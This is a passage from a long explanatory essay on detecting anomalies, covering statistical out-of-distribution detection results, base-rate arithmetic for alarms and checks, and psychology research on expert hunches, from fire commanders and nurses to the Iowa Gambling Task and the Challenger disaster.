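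The density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times the density where the samples lie. Samples still almost never land near the centre, because there is so much less volume there than further out. A detector that flags low density would rate the centre as the most normal point. An auditor, by contrast, would suspect that someone had made up a ledger in which every expense claim came to exactly the average amount.

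Real image models showed similar behaviour. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of model on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of frogs, horses, trucks and the like, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits a model needs to encode each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, so fewer bits mean higher density. One model, Glow, needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for house numbers.

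Over 3,072 numbers that difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so Glow gave a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical familiar photograph. Yet none of the images Glow generated looked like house numbers. A model trained on house numbers also didn't give a higher density to photographs of frogs and trucks. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that unfamiliar images get a higher density particularly when they are simpler than the familiar ones.

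In a follow-up, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether an input's density is typical, instead of whether it is high. Their test takes a batch of *M* inputs and accepts it as familiar if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

where *H* is the average of −log *p* for familiar inputs and *ε* is a tolerance. In the Gaussian example, this rejects the centre and accepts points about 31.6 away from it. The test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where density had failed, but for the same pair of image collections its success varied drastically with the model.

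The typicality test also misses some abnormal points. In the Gaussian example, a point whose first feature is 31.6 and whose other 999 features are exactly zero lies at the typical distance, so it passes. But its first feature is more than 31 standard deviations from the average, which no real sample would show. The typical set is also hard to identify for data such as natural photographs, as *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out.

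Zhang and co-workers disputed the typicality explanation in 2021. They argued that the image models failed because their density estimates were slightly wrong, and that very small errors are enough to cause the failure. If they are right, a perfect model of the familiar images would not fail on house numbers, at least if no picture could belong to both collections.

### How the description changes the answer

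Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model isn't enough, because density depends on how you describe the data. If you replace a measurement *x* by another measurement *z* that carries the same information, the density changes to

$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dz}{dx}\right|^{-1}$$

Where the new scale spreads values apart, the density falls, and where it squeezes them together, the density rises.

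Take a glazier who cuts square panes with sides of up to one metre. Suppose we know the distribution of the sides exactly, and its density is 1.5√*x*. We could describe the same panes by their area, *z* = *x*², in which case *dz/dx* = 2*x*. For a small pane and the largest one, this gives:

| Pane | Density by side | Density by area |
|---|---|---|
| Side 0.25 m | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Side 1 m | 1.5 | 0.75 |

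The large pane has twice the probability density of the small one when panes are measured by side length, but half when they are measured by area. A detector that flags the 5% of panes with the lowest density will flag those under about 14 cm across if it uses side length, and those over about 97 cm across if it uses area, even though neither version is wrong about the panes.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any ranking of points from normal to abnormal, the data can be re-described so that its density follows that ranking. It can also be re-described so that the density is equal everywhere and can't distinguish any point from any other. No amount of data solves this problem, which they contrast with ordinary classification, where a poor description should stop mattering once a learner has enough data.

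They suggest dividing the density by a second density *b*, which describes how anomalies are distributed. Changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose *b*. The glazier will suspect small panes if he expects mistaken orders to be spread evenly over all side lengths, and large panes if he expects them to be spread evenly over all areas.

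The proof is for continuous measurements and doesn't carry over directly to text. Le Lan and Dinh think a similar problem arises there, because someone has to decide which sentences count as the same, much as the clerk has to sort requests into kinds. This is a problem for a simple form of the reduction claim, in which people learn from experience what is frequent and use that to recognise what is abnormal. They also need to know which differences count. They may have learned that elsewhere, so the argument doesn't show that this knowledge is inborn.

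### When a learner can learn to detect the unfamiliar

Computer scientists have also asked in general when a learner that has seen only familiar cases can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their own conference paper of 2022 on this. They measure a detector *h* by its risk

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

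where *R*ⁱⁿ is its error on familiar cases, *R*ᵒᵘᵗ is its error on unfamiliar ones, and *α* is the share of unfamiliar cases, which the learner doesn't know. Detection is learnable if some method gets as close as you like to the lowest possible risk, given enough familiar examples, whichever of the allowed worlds it turns out to be in.

Detection isn't learnable if every possible world is allowed, because some cases could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose 10% of honest messages are short and urgent, and so are 50% of fraudulent ones. If 1% of all messages are fraudulent, then 9.9% of all messages are honest and urgent while 0.5% are fraudulent and urgent, so the best detector lets urgent messages through. If half of all messages are fraudulent, those shares become 5% and 25%, so the best detector stops them. The learner trains on the same honest messages in both worlds, so its training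 data can't determine which detector is better.

Fang and colleagues show that the problem can remain even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never coincide. It remains whenever the set of detectors has limited flexibility (formally, a finite VC dimension), includes for each input at least one detector that rejects it, and has no upper limit on how many inputs a detector may accept. For standard fully connected neural networks, they show that a large enough network can learn to detect anything unfamiliar, in every world without overlap, if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

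They also prove a more encouraging theorem for a learner that faces only a finite number of possible baselines. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each baseline and any margin *ε*, a single detector must keep its errors on familiar and on unfamiliar cases both within *ε* of the best possible, whatever unfamiliar cases come with that baseline.

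*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result and adds more positive ones. It distinguishes cases where you can tell in advance how many examples will be enough from cases where you find out only during learning.

| What the learner can take for granted | Can it learn to detect the unfamiliar? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No (Fang and colleagues) |
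| Familiar and unfamiliar cases never coincide | Not in general, even without a limit on examples (Garov and Chaudhuri) |
| They are always more than some fixed distance apart | Yes, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it needs (Garov and Chaudhuri) |
| They are always more than a fixed distance apart, and familiar cases lie in a region of limited size | Yes, and the number has a known limit (Garov and Chaudhuri) |
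| There are finitely many possible baselines and the inputs are bounded | Yes, exactly when the compatibility condition holds (Fang and colleagues) |

The fixed distance helps because it lets the learner accept anything close enough to an example it has seen. Suppose all honest payments are under €10,000, fraudulent amounts always differ from every possible honest amount by more than €500, and we divide the range into 20 bands of €500. Once the learner has seen one honest payment in a band, it can accept every amount in that band, so it raises false alarms only in bands where it has seen none. If an honest payment falls in a given band with probability *p*, that band is still empty after *n* payments with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It therefore adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the expected false alarm rate, which is at most about 1/(2.72*n*). After 1,000 payments, the expected rate across all 20 bands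 is at most about 0.7%.

With ten features instead of one, each cut into 20 steps, there are about ten trillion boxes to fill, and the guarantee is of little use. The assumption of a gap may also be false. It is plausible in what Fang and colleagues call far detection, where the unfamiliar cases are very different from the familiar ones, such as handwritten digits among photographs of animals. In near detection, familiar and unfamiliar cases are similar and may overlap, and their theorems suggest that it may not be learnable. Detecting fraud is near detection because fraudsters try to make their requests look as much like honest ones as they can.

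Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a version of the theorem Zador cites, that no learning method does well on every dataset. A person or machine that reliably notices abnormal situations must therefore have an inductive bias that suits its environment. The theorems don't establish whether that bias came from evolution, earlier experience or an engineer.

### Detection methods and their baselines

In practice, as Garov and Chaudhuri say, detection methods work reasonably well on the usual tests, perhaps because the test data happen to have convenient properties such as large gaps. Many methods start from a network that sorts inputs into known classes. The network gives each class *k* a score *f*ₖ, and the simplest method treats an input as familiar if the highest share,

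$$\max_k \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_c e^{f_c}}$$

is above some threshold. If a network scores a picture 6 for cat, 1 for dog and 1 for horse, cat gets 98.7%. But a picture that scores 1, −4 and −4 also gets 98.7%, because the formula only compares the classes with one another. This second picture hardly resembles a cat at all. It just resembles a dog or a horse even less. A newer method uses the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, which is 6.0 for the first picture and 1.0 for the second, so it can tell them apart. Other methods measure an input's distance from the training examples.

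All of these get their baseline from training, so the clerk's firm would have to train a new detector for each subsidiary. Wu and colleagues, in work presented at a 2026 conference, instead give a language model a set of normal examples each time they use it, and train it to judge how much a new case differs from them. The training includes both real anomalies and ordinary cases from a different data set, which the model has to treat as abnormal. For instance, a healthy reading from one machine becomes an anomaly among readings from another. The model thus learns to compare new cases with whatever baseline it is given. Wu and colleagues report that it performs about as well as specialised detectors on measurements over time, computer logs and tables, and that it works on data sets it wasn't trained on.

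With an ordinary chatbot, you can describe the baseline in the prompt. *AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o on five collections of texts, treating one category in each as the anomaly. The prompt named either only the normal categories or the abnormal one as well. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal text, so guessing gets 0.5. For comparison, the table includes the best of 18 detectors trained on normal examples.

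| Texts | Best trained detector | GPT-4o, normal categories named | GPT-4o, abnormal category named too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| BBC News | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| N24 News | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| SMS spam | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The best trained detector beat GPT-4o on three of the five collections when GPT-4o was told only what was normal, but GPT-4o won on all five when it was also told what to look for. (GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better in both conditions.) The clerk's firm can describe its normal business to a model, but it can't tell the model to look for a kind of fraud that nobody has tried yet.

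Normal examples in a prompt also have limits. If the firm supplies 200 past requests, the same calculation as for the newcomer shows that a kind of honest request making up 1.5% of the business could be missing, and the model may flag it every time. If two of the 200 were undetected frauds, the baseline includes fraud. Someone also has to decide which 200 to supply, which is again the choice of reference class.

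Making up more normal examples is risky too. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write extra examples for detectors that had only a few real ones. This raised one detector's average score from 0.56 to 0.74. But the score of another detector, which relies on how closely examples cluster together, fell from 0.70 to 0.62, whereas the full set of real examples would have raised it to 0.81.

### Training on unusual examples

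Another remedy is to show the detector some abnormal cases during training. Fang and colleagues report that methods that do this perform much better than those that don't. In effect, the examples supply the guess about anomalies that Le Lan and Dinh say someone has to make. But Fang and colleagues call it a strong assumption that such examples will be available, and they leave these methods out of their theory.

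The benefit of training examples depends on which ones you choose. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with forks. A network that has learned well from forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, because four lies between the numbers it was trained on. A fork with two or six tines is harder, even if its material, shape and lighting are familiar, because the number of tines is outside the training range. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, differs even more from the training examples.

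The author suggests adding cases like these and varying things that shouldn't matter, such as lighting or the pattern on a surface, so that the network learns to ignore them. The essay is mainly about applying this to AI systems' ethical judgement, by training them on decisions much weightier than those they usually face. The author thinks this should help but doesn't know how much.

This remedy is limited because someone has to think of the examples. A system trained on every known kind of email fraud can also handle cases that fall between them, but the next fraudster may phone instead, using a copy of the director's voice. Fraudsters also have a reason to look for whatever the training left out.

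### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector has a problem when danger is rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous. This is the base rate, meaning how often danger occurs before you consider any particular sign of it. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of dangerous situations and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones.

In a million situations, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and it goes off in 9,999 of those. So only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are true, or about one in a hundred. As a formula:

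$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0001\times0.99}{0.0001\times0.99 + 0.9999\times0.01} \approx 0.0098$$

Catching the last 1% of dangerous situations would hardly change this. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are true to 9%. The rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be true. The scores in the table above don't show this problem because they don't depend on how rare anomalies are.

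A second sign can help a lot. If another alarm with the same error rates also went off, and its errors were independent of the first alarm's, the chance of danger would rise from 1% to nearly 50%. But signs often occur together for innocent reasons. At the company that buys businesses, honest deals are both secret and hurried, so once you have noticed the secrecy, the hurry adds little evidence that a deal is dishonest.

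Even if the clerk's hunches are as good as this detector, about 99 in 100 of her suspicions will be wrong. If she handles 5,000 requests a year, she will have about 50 false alarms a year and see a real fraud about once every two years.

### When it pays to stop and check

It doesn't follow that she should ignore her hunches. Checking is worth it when

$$p \times L > C$$

where *p* is the chance of danger, *L* is the loss that checking would prevent and *C* is the cost of checking. After an alarm, *p* is 0.98%. If the €48,000 would be gone for good, the expected loss is about €470. If ringing the director costs €20 in time and annoyance, she should ring, though she will almost certainly find that nothing is wrong.

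Before any alarm, the chance of fraud is 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss on a €48,000 payment is €4.80, which is less than the €20 cost of ringing to check it. If all 5,000 payments in a year were for €48,000, ringing about every one would cost €100,000 and save about €24,000. Ringing only after an alarm would cost about €1,000 and save nearly as much. A detector is therefore very valuable even if 99% of its alarms are false, provided that checking is cheap.

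The same formula shows when the firm doesn't need a detector. For payments above €200,000, the expected loss is more than €20 even without an alarm, so the firm can require a call every time. For a €500 payment, she shouldn't call even after an alarm, because the expected loss is only €4.90.

The calculation assumes that the check works. If the clerk had replied to the message instead of ringing the number in the staff directory, the fraudster would have confirmed his own request. The calculation also changes if delaying an honest payment would cost the firm more than about €450, in which case she should pay despite the alarm. The fraudster makes checking look expensive by writing that the money must go out before the banks close, and he makes it awkward by asking her to keep the payment quiet. Both tricks target *C*, and they could succeed even if the clerk's sense of danger were perfect.

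### Deferring to a person

An AI system that isn't sure can do what the clerk did and ask someone. This avoids many mistakes at little cost, as long as the system handles few cases. But a system that handles a million payments a day, with the error rates above, would raise about 10,000 alarms. At five minutes each, they would keep about 105 people busy for eight hours a day, and each of these people would find a real fraud about once a day among 96 alarms. (The reviewers' own sense of what is normal may also drift under such conditions.)

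The firm could raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but it would then miss more frauds. It could instead use the pausing formula and send people only the alarms where *p* × *L* is large. The system would then have to estimate how likely the danger is and what is at stake, as well as notice that a case is odd.

The person who answers an alarm also needs the right baseline. The clerk could settle an alarm about her own office in a minute. A reviewer in another country who checks payments for 300 firms has no better baseline for any of them than the system has, and will often have to call the firm anyway.

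A system can also defer only if it notices something unusual, so it won't ask about a fraud that looks normal to it. And it needs something safe to do until the answer comes. A payment can usually wait until Monday, but a self-driving car in the fast lane has to act before anyone could reply. Stopping is safe on some roads and could be fatal on others, so the car has to recognise its situation before it can choose how to be cautious.

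## Studies of adults whose work or choices depend on hunches

Fire commanders often have to act before anyone could advise them. Psychologists have studied them and people in similar jobs to find out where fast judgements come from and how good they are.

### Fire commanders

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The officers recounted 32 difficult incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 points where the officer could have done something else. At 127 of these points, the officers recognised the situation as typical of its kind and did the typical thing. They compared options at only 18. The researchers had expected officers under time pressure to compare only two options, and had thought this a radical idea. The officers estimated that they made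 most of these decisions in under a minute, and they rarely felt that they had chosen between options at all.

Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes three levels of it. At the simplest level, the commander matches the scene to a kind of fire he knows, and so knows what to expect, which signs to watch, what he can hope to achieve and what to do. At the second level, something happens that he didn't expect, so he looks for another explanation that fits. At the third, he is unsure whether an action will work, so he imagines carrying it out. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan or moves on to the next one that comes to mind. He takes the first plan that seems good enough rather than looking for the best.

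One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped off a highway overpass and was hanging on the metal supports of a sign. He considered a standard harness, but realised that turning her over to attach it would be dangerous. He rejected a standard strap for much the same reason, and couldn't think of another simple way to attach it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. All this took less than a minute. But those belts fit sturdy people in thick coats, and the woman slipped out of hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that an ordinary rope would have been better, but it hadn't occurred to him because firefighters no longer thought of ropes as rescue equipment.

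In the best-known case, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water didn't have the effect he expected, and the room was becoming very hot and very quiet. He didn't recognize what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues infer that he was reacting to the mismatch with his expectations. He expected water on the source of a fire to cool the room, and he expected a very hot fire to be loud. Like the clerk with the Friday message, he didn't need to remember a similar danger, because he knew how ordinary fires behave.

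Other incidents suggest that commanders learn such expectations on the job. At a plastics factory, firefighters reported that the roof felt spongy, which can mean it is about to collapse. Their commander went up to feel it himself, because any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people.

A fire at an oil pumping station is stronger evidence. It burned for a week, and the local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. They struggled for two days, argued fiercely about what to do, and stopped on the third day to plan. "Our heads were like stone," one of them recalled. They eventually brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size, and the consultants saw immediately what was needed. The chiefs were as intelligent as they had been the week before, so they probably lacked only experience of this kind of fire.

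### What the interviews can't show

The story of the floor collapse has become tidier over time. In the version in Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, the officer got his crew out without knowing why, and the floor fell a minute after they had reassembled outside. But the original report also contains a longer account the officer gave ten years after the fire. He had sent one of his men out for a break, and the others, not knowing this, reported the man missing. The officer stayed behind to find out where he was, and had to jump out of a window when the floor of the next room collapsed. He could also say what had bothered him: "If you cool something down, it becomes cool and this didn't." He may have known this at the time or worked it out later, and we can't determine which from an interview.

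People can also be wrong about why they did something, even soon afterwards. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour with plausible theories because they can't observe what caused it. Klein's team tried to avoid this problem by asking officers what they had seen and heard at each moment, and never simply asking why they had acted. The team still describes the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not firm evidence for its model.

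A bigger problem is that nobody counted the failures. To judge a commander's hunches, you need to know how often he felt uneasy and was right, how often he felt uneasy and nothing happened, and how often he felt fine just before a disaster. Klein and colleagues chose challenging or unusual incidents, and they weren't trying to check whether the decisions were correct. An officer may also remember the one time he pulled his crew out of a dangerous house and forget the ten times the house turned out to be safe.

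### Nurses and newborn infants

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used similar interviews in 1993 to study nurses in newborn intensive care. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, they interviewed 22 nurses with an average of 13 years' experience. These nurses could sometimes tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the nurses at first couldn't say how they knew. By taking them through particular cases in detail, the researchers found a range of signs, some of which hadn't yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. Nurses from a different hospital confirmed these signs, and a training programme now teaches them to new nurses.

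A few of the signs were the opposite of those that indicate infection in adults. This is good evidence that the nurses had learned these signs, because an inherited sensitivity to sick people, or long experience with sick adults, would have misled them.

Single signs may also mean very little. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, discusses NEC, a serious bowel disease that can begin with any of several small changes. Nearly all infants in intensive care show each of these changes at some point, so experienced nurses look for clusters and follow the changes over time, which requires having seen the infant before. Suppose each of three signs appears on 10% of days in infants without the disease. If the signs are independent, all three will appear on the same day about once in 1,000 days. In practice they probably aren't independent, so the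 cluster would be less informative than this.

These studies have the same weakness as the interviews with firefighters, since they don't report how often nurses worried about infants who turned out to be well.

### Real and random chess positions

Chess allows a much cleaner test, because an experimenter can remove the patterns players have learned from experience and keep everything else the same. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner a board for five seconds, then asked each to set up the position from memory. On positions from real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares instead, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players remembered only a few pieces.

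The master remembered more only when the pieces formed arrangements he knew, so his advantage wasn't simply a better memory. Chase and Simon thought he saw a familiar group of pieces as one unit, much as a reader sees a word instead of separate letters. They estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. Chess is too recent for anyone to have inherited them.

The experiment had only three players, but later studies mostly support it. Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled several of these studies in 1996 and found that strong players do remember slightly more of a random position than weak ones, perhaps because a few familiar patterns appear by chance.

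It is less clear that recognition explains why masters find good moves. Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds tested this in 1982 with random positions. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker players did, but still chose better moves when they had time to think. Some of their skill must lie in working out what will happen next, or in judging the results. This limits how much of expertise Simon's view of intuition as recognition can explain, but it doesn't refute that view, since working things out isn't intuition.

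### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying mistaken intuitions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty was as strong as ever. When he and Klein began working together, they expected to disagree on many things. They ended up agreeing that a professional's hunch deserves trust only under two conditions:

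1. The environment is regular, so that there are reliable signs of what will happen.
2. The person has had plenty of practice in it, with quick and clear feedback.

A building that is about to collapse probably shows some warning signs, and so does an infant with an infection. A share price that is about to rise probably doesn't, because buyers would already have responded to any reliable public sign by pushing the price up. Philip Tetlock's study, which Kahneman and Klein also cite, found that political experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. But an environment can be regular without being predictable in every case. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands but still learn which bets are favourable.

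Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined each one by feeling the patient's tongue, and he was usually right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself.

Even where there is something to learn, people apply what they have learned inconsistently. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a simple formula that predicted the clinician's own judgements from the test scores. On new cases, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Each formula contains only the clinician's usual way of weighing the scores, but it applies those weights the same way every time,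 whereas the clinician's weighing varies from day to day.

Kahneman and Klein also distinguish between noticing that a situation is odd and noticing that your own judgement is unsound. Experts can be good at the first, because the situation breaks a pattern they know. People are much worse at the second, because their confidence depends largely on whether the information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. So the clerk can put some trust in her sense that the Friday message is unusual, but shouldn't put much in her confidence that it is fraud.

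The two men still differ about how to use hunches. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that people should treat a gut feeling as important data and then deliberately evaluate it. Kahneman advised postponing intuition for as long as possible and was more doubtful about it when a problem is fairly unusual, but he accepted that people have to follow it when time is short. The clerk has time to make a phone call, whereas the officer in the burning house had no time to investigate and risked little by leaving compared with staying.

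### Doctors' gut feeling about sick children

Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues counted both the successes and the false alarms in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012). Doctors in Flanders examined 3,890 children and teenagers. They recorded whether each illness seemed severe and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why. The researchers then checked who was admitted to hospital with a serious infection.

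The most interesting group is the 3,369 patients whose illness the doctors had judged not to be severe:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No such feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

A useful measure of such a warning is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the feeling occurs in the two groups:

$$\frac{P(\text{feeling}\mid\text{serious})}{P(\text{feeling}\mid\text{not serious})} = \frac{2/6}{44/3363} \approx 25.5$$

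The feeling was therefore about 25 times as common among the children who had a serious infection. When it was present, the chance of a serious infection rose from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23. Most of the alarms were false, as expected from the arithmetic in the previous section, but taking another look at 23 children is worthwhile to find one who is dangerously ill.

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 82. Even at the bottom of that range, the feeling would be a useful warning, though it was absent in four of the six serious cases.

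This case fits the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set out because family doctors see children with ordinary illnesses every day. They rarely see a serious infection and so get little practice at recognising one, but they can notice when a child doesn't look like the usual cases. Van den Bruel and colleagues found that the gut feeling went with things like drowsiness, abnormal breathing and a child who didn't laugh, which stand out against ordinary illness. The strongest influence from outside the examination was a parent's worry that this illness was different from earlier ones. The odds of a gut feeling were about 36 times as high when a parent said this. The parents may have known little about medicine, but they could compare the illness with their own child's earlier ones in a way the doctor couldn't.

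### Detecting lies

Almost everyone has had decades of practice at judging whether other people are telling the truth. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments on this skill in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). In a typical experiment, people watch or listen to strangers and say which ones are lying. The 24,483 judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and accepted 61% of the true statements. Police officers and others who deal with liars at work did no better than anyone else.

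These judgements are weak evidence by the same measure as before, the likelihood ratio. People called 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, so the ratio is 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. If one statement in 100 is a lie, a person's impression that a particular statement is a lie raises the probability that it is one from 1% to only about 1.2%.

Lie detection meets neither condition. In an earlier analysis, from 2003, DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had little or no connection with it. Liars make about as much eye contact as honest people, for example, though many people believe they avoid it. Feedback is also poor, because people seldom find out that they believed a lie, and someone wrongly accused of lying may be unable to prove they told the truth. As a result, experience makes people more confident in their judgments without making them better at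 detecting lies.

These experiments mostly use strangers and trivial lies, while people outside the laboratory often discover lies from documents, witnesses or a confession. Bond and DePaulo also found that judges did somewhat better when they already had some experience of the speaker, which gave them a rough baseline. The clerk would be foolish to rely on how honest a caller sounds. Her hunch is more trustworthy because payments come in to her office in a regular pattern that she sees every day.

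### The Iowa Gambling Task

None of these studies measured when a feeling arises. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio believed that people can sense in their bodies that something is wrong before they know what it is. He based this partly on observations of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Such patients can score well on intelligence tests and still make disastrous decisions about money and work, like the man in Sutskever's example. Damasio suggested that past outcomes become linked to bodily reactions, which he called somatic markers, and that these steer healthy people away from bad choices.

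Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a card game in 1994 to test this. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and repeatedly takes a card from one of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. The player doesn't know that the game will end after 100 cards, or that the decks work like this:

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
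|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, $1,250 in total | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, $250 in total | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much. Healthy players usually sampled all four decks, then moved towards C and D as the losses mounted. The patients kept returning to A and B.

In a 1997 study in *Science*, the researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats even slightly. Ten healthy people and six patients played. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, an experimenter asked them what they knew and how they felt about the game. After about ten cards, the healthy players started to sweat before choosing from a bad deck, though none of them expressed suspicion until much later. By about card 50 they all had a hunch that A and B were riskier, and by about card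 80 seven of the ten could explain why. The other three never could, but they still played well.

The patients never showed the warning response and never reported a hunch. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does.

### Did the players already know?

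Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) suspected that the questions had been too vague. People who are asked what they know about a game may leave out anything they aren't sure of. So Maia and McClelland repeated the game with healthy players and asked much more specific questions, such as how good each deck was on a scale from −10 to +10, and which one the player would choose if they had to stick with it. Players who chose well nearly always had enough conscious knowledge to explain their choices. They could identify the good decks more reliably than they chose them.

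This removes the best evidence that the feeling came before the knowledge. It also shows that whether people can report the steps behind a judgement depends on how you ask them. The nurses likewise couldn't explain their judgements until someone took them through particular cases. The clerk might say "I don't know, it's just odd" about the Friday message, but answer immediately if someone asked who normally sends her new payees.

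Maia and McClelland didn't measure skin conductance or test patients, so their result doesn't show that bodily feelings are useless. Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that their theory had never required people to be ignorant. They said their important claim was that emotion helps people decide well, whether or not they are aware of it. They could still cite the three patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway.

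But the patients may have played badly because they had trouble changing their minds, not because they lacked a warning. In the original game, the bad decks pay well for the first few cards before any large loss appears, so players have to give up an early preference. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came sooner, and patients with damage to the same region played about as well as healthy people.

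The skin response is also hard to interpret. In 2002, Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the card game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Healthy players still chose the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing from them than from the bad ones. This suggests that the response sometimes reflects how much is at stake rather than whether a choice is bad. In 2001, Nigel North and Ronan O'Carroll found that people with spinal injuries, who get much less feedback from their bodies, played normally. Damasio's theory could explain this result because it allows for the brain to simulate a bodily reaction, but that also makes the theory harder to test.

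Boban Simonovic and colleagues pooled the skin-conductance studies in 2019 and found that stronger responses were modestly associated with better play. So feelings are probably involved in learning to avoid bad decks, but the game doesn't show that they come first or that people need them.

The results of the game also don't separate what people learn from what they inherit. The players learned within 100 cards which decks lose money, but they already disliked losing before they started. Something similar may be true of the clerk, who knew from experience that the message was unusual but perhaps hadn't learned from experience why she should care.

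### How abnormal things come to seem normal

People learn what is normal from what happens around them, so they can come to see abnormal things as normal if those things keep happening without consequences. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her main example, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

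Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage them. But after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind it, so they decided the risk was acceptable. The next flights went well.

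Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied it, decided that the risk was acceptable, and launched. Each time, they compared the new damage with the damage they had already accepted, rather than with their original expectation of no damage. In her account, people followed the rules and didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives or conceal what they had found. The warnings looked weak or ambiguous when they arrived one at a time.

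A series of successes is also weaker evidence than it feels. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. By the same calculation as for the newcomer at the pump maker, if each flight had nearly a 12% chance of disaster, there would still be a 5% chance of 24 successes in a row. The earlier flights therefore couldn't rule out a risk that nobody would knowingly have accepted.

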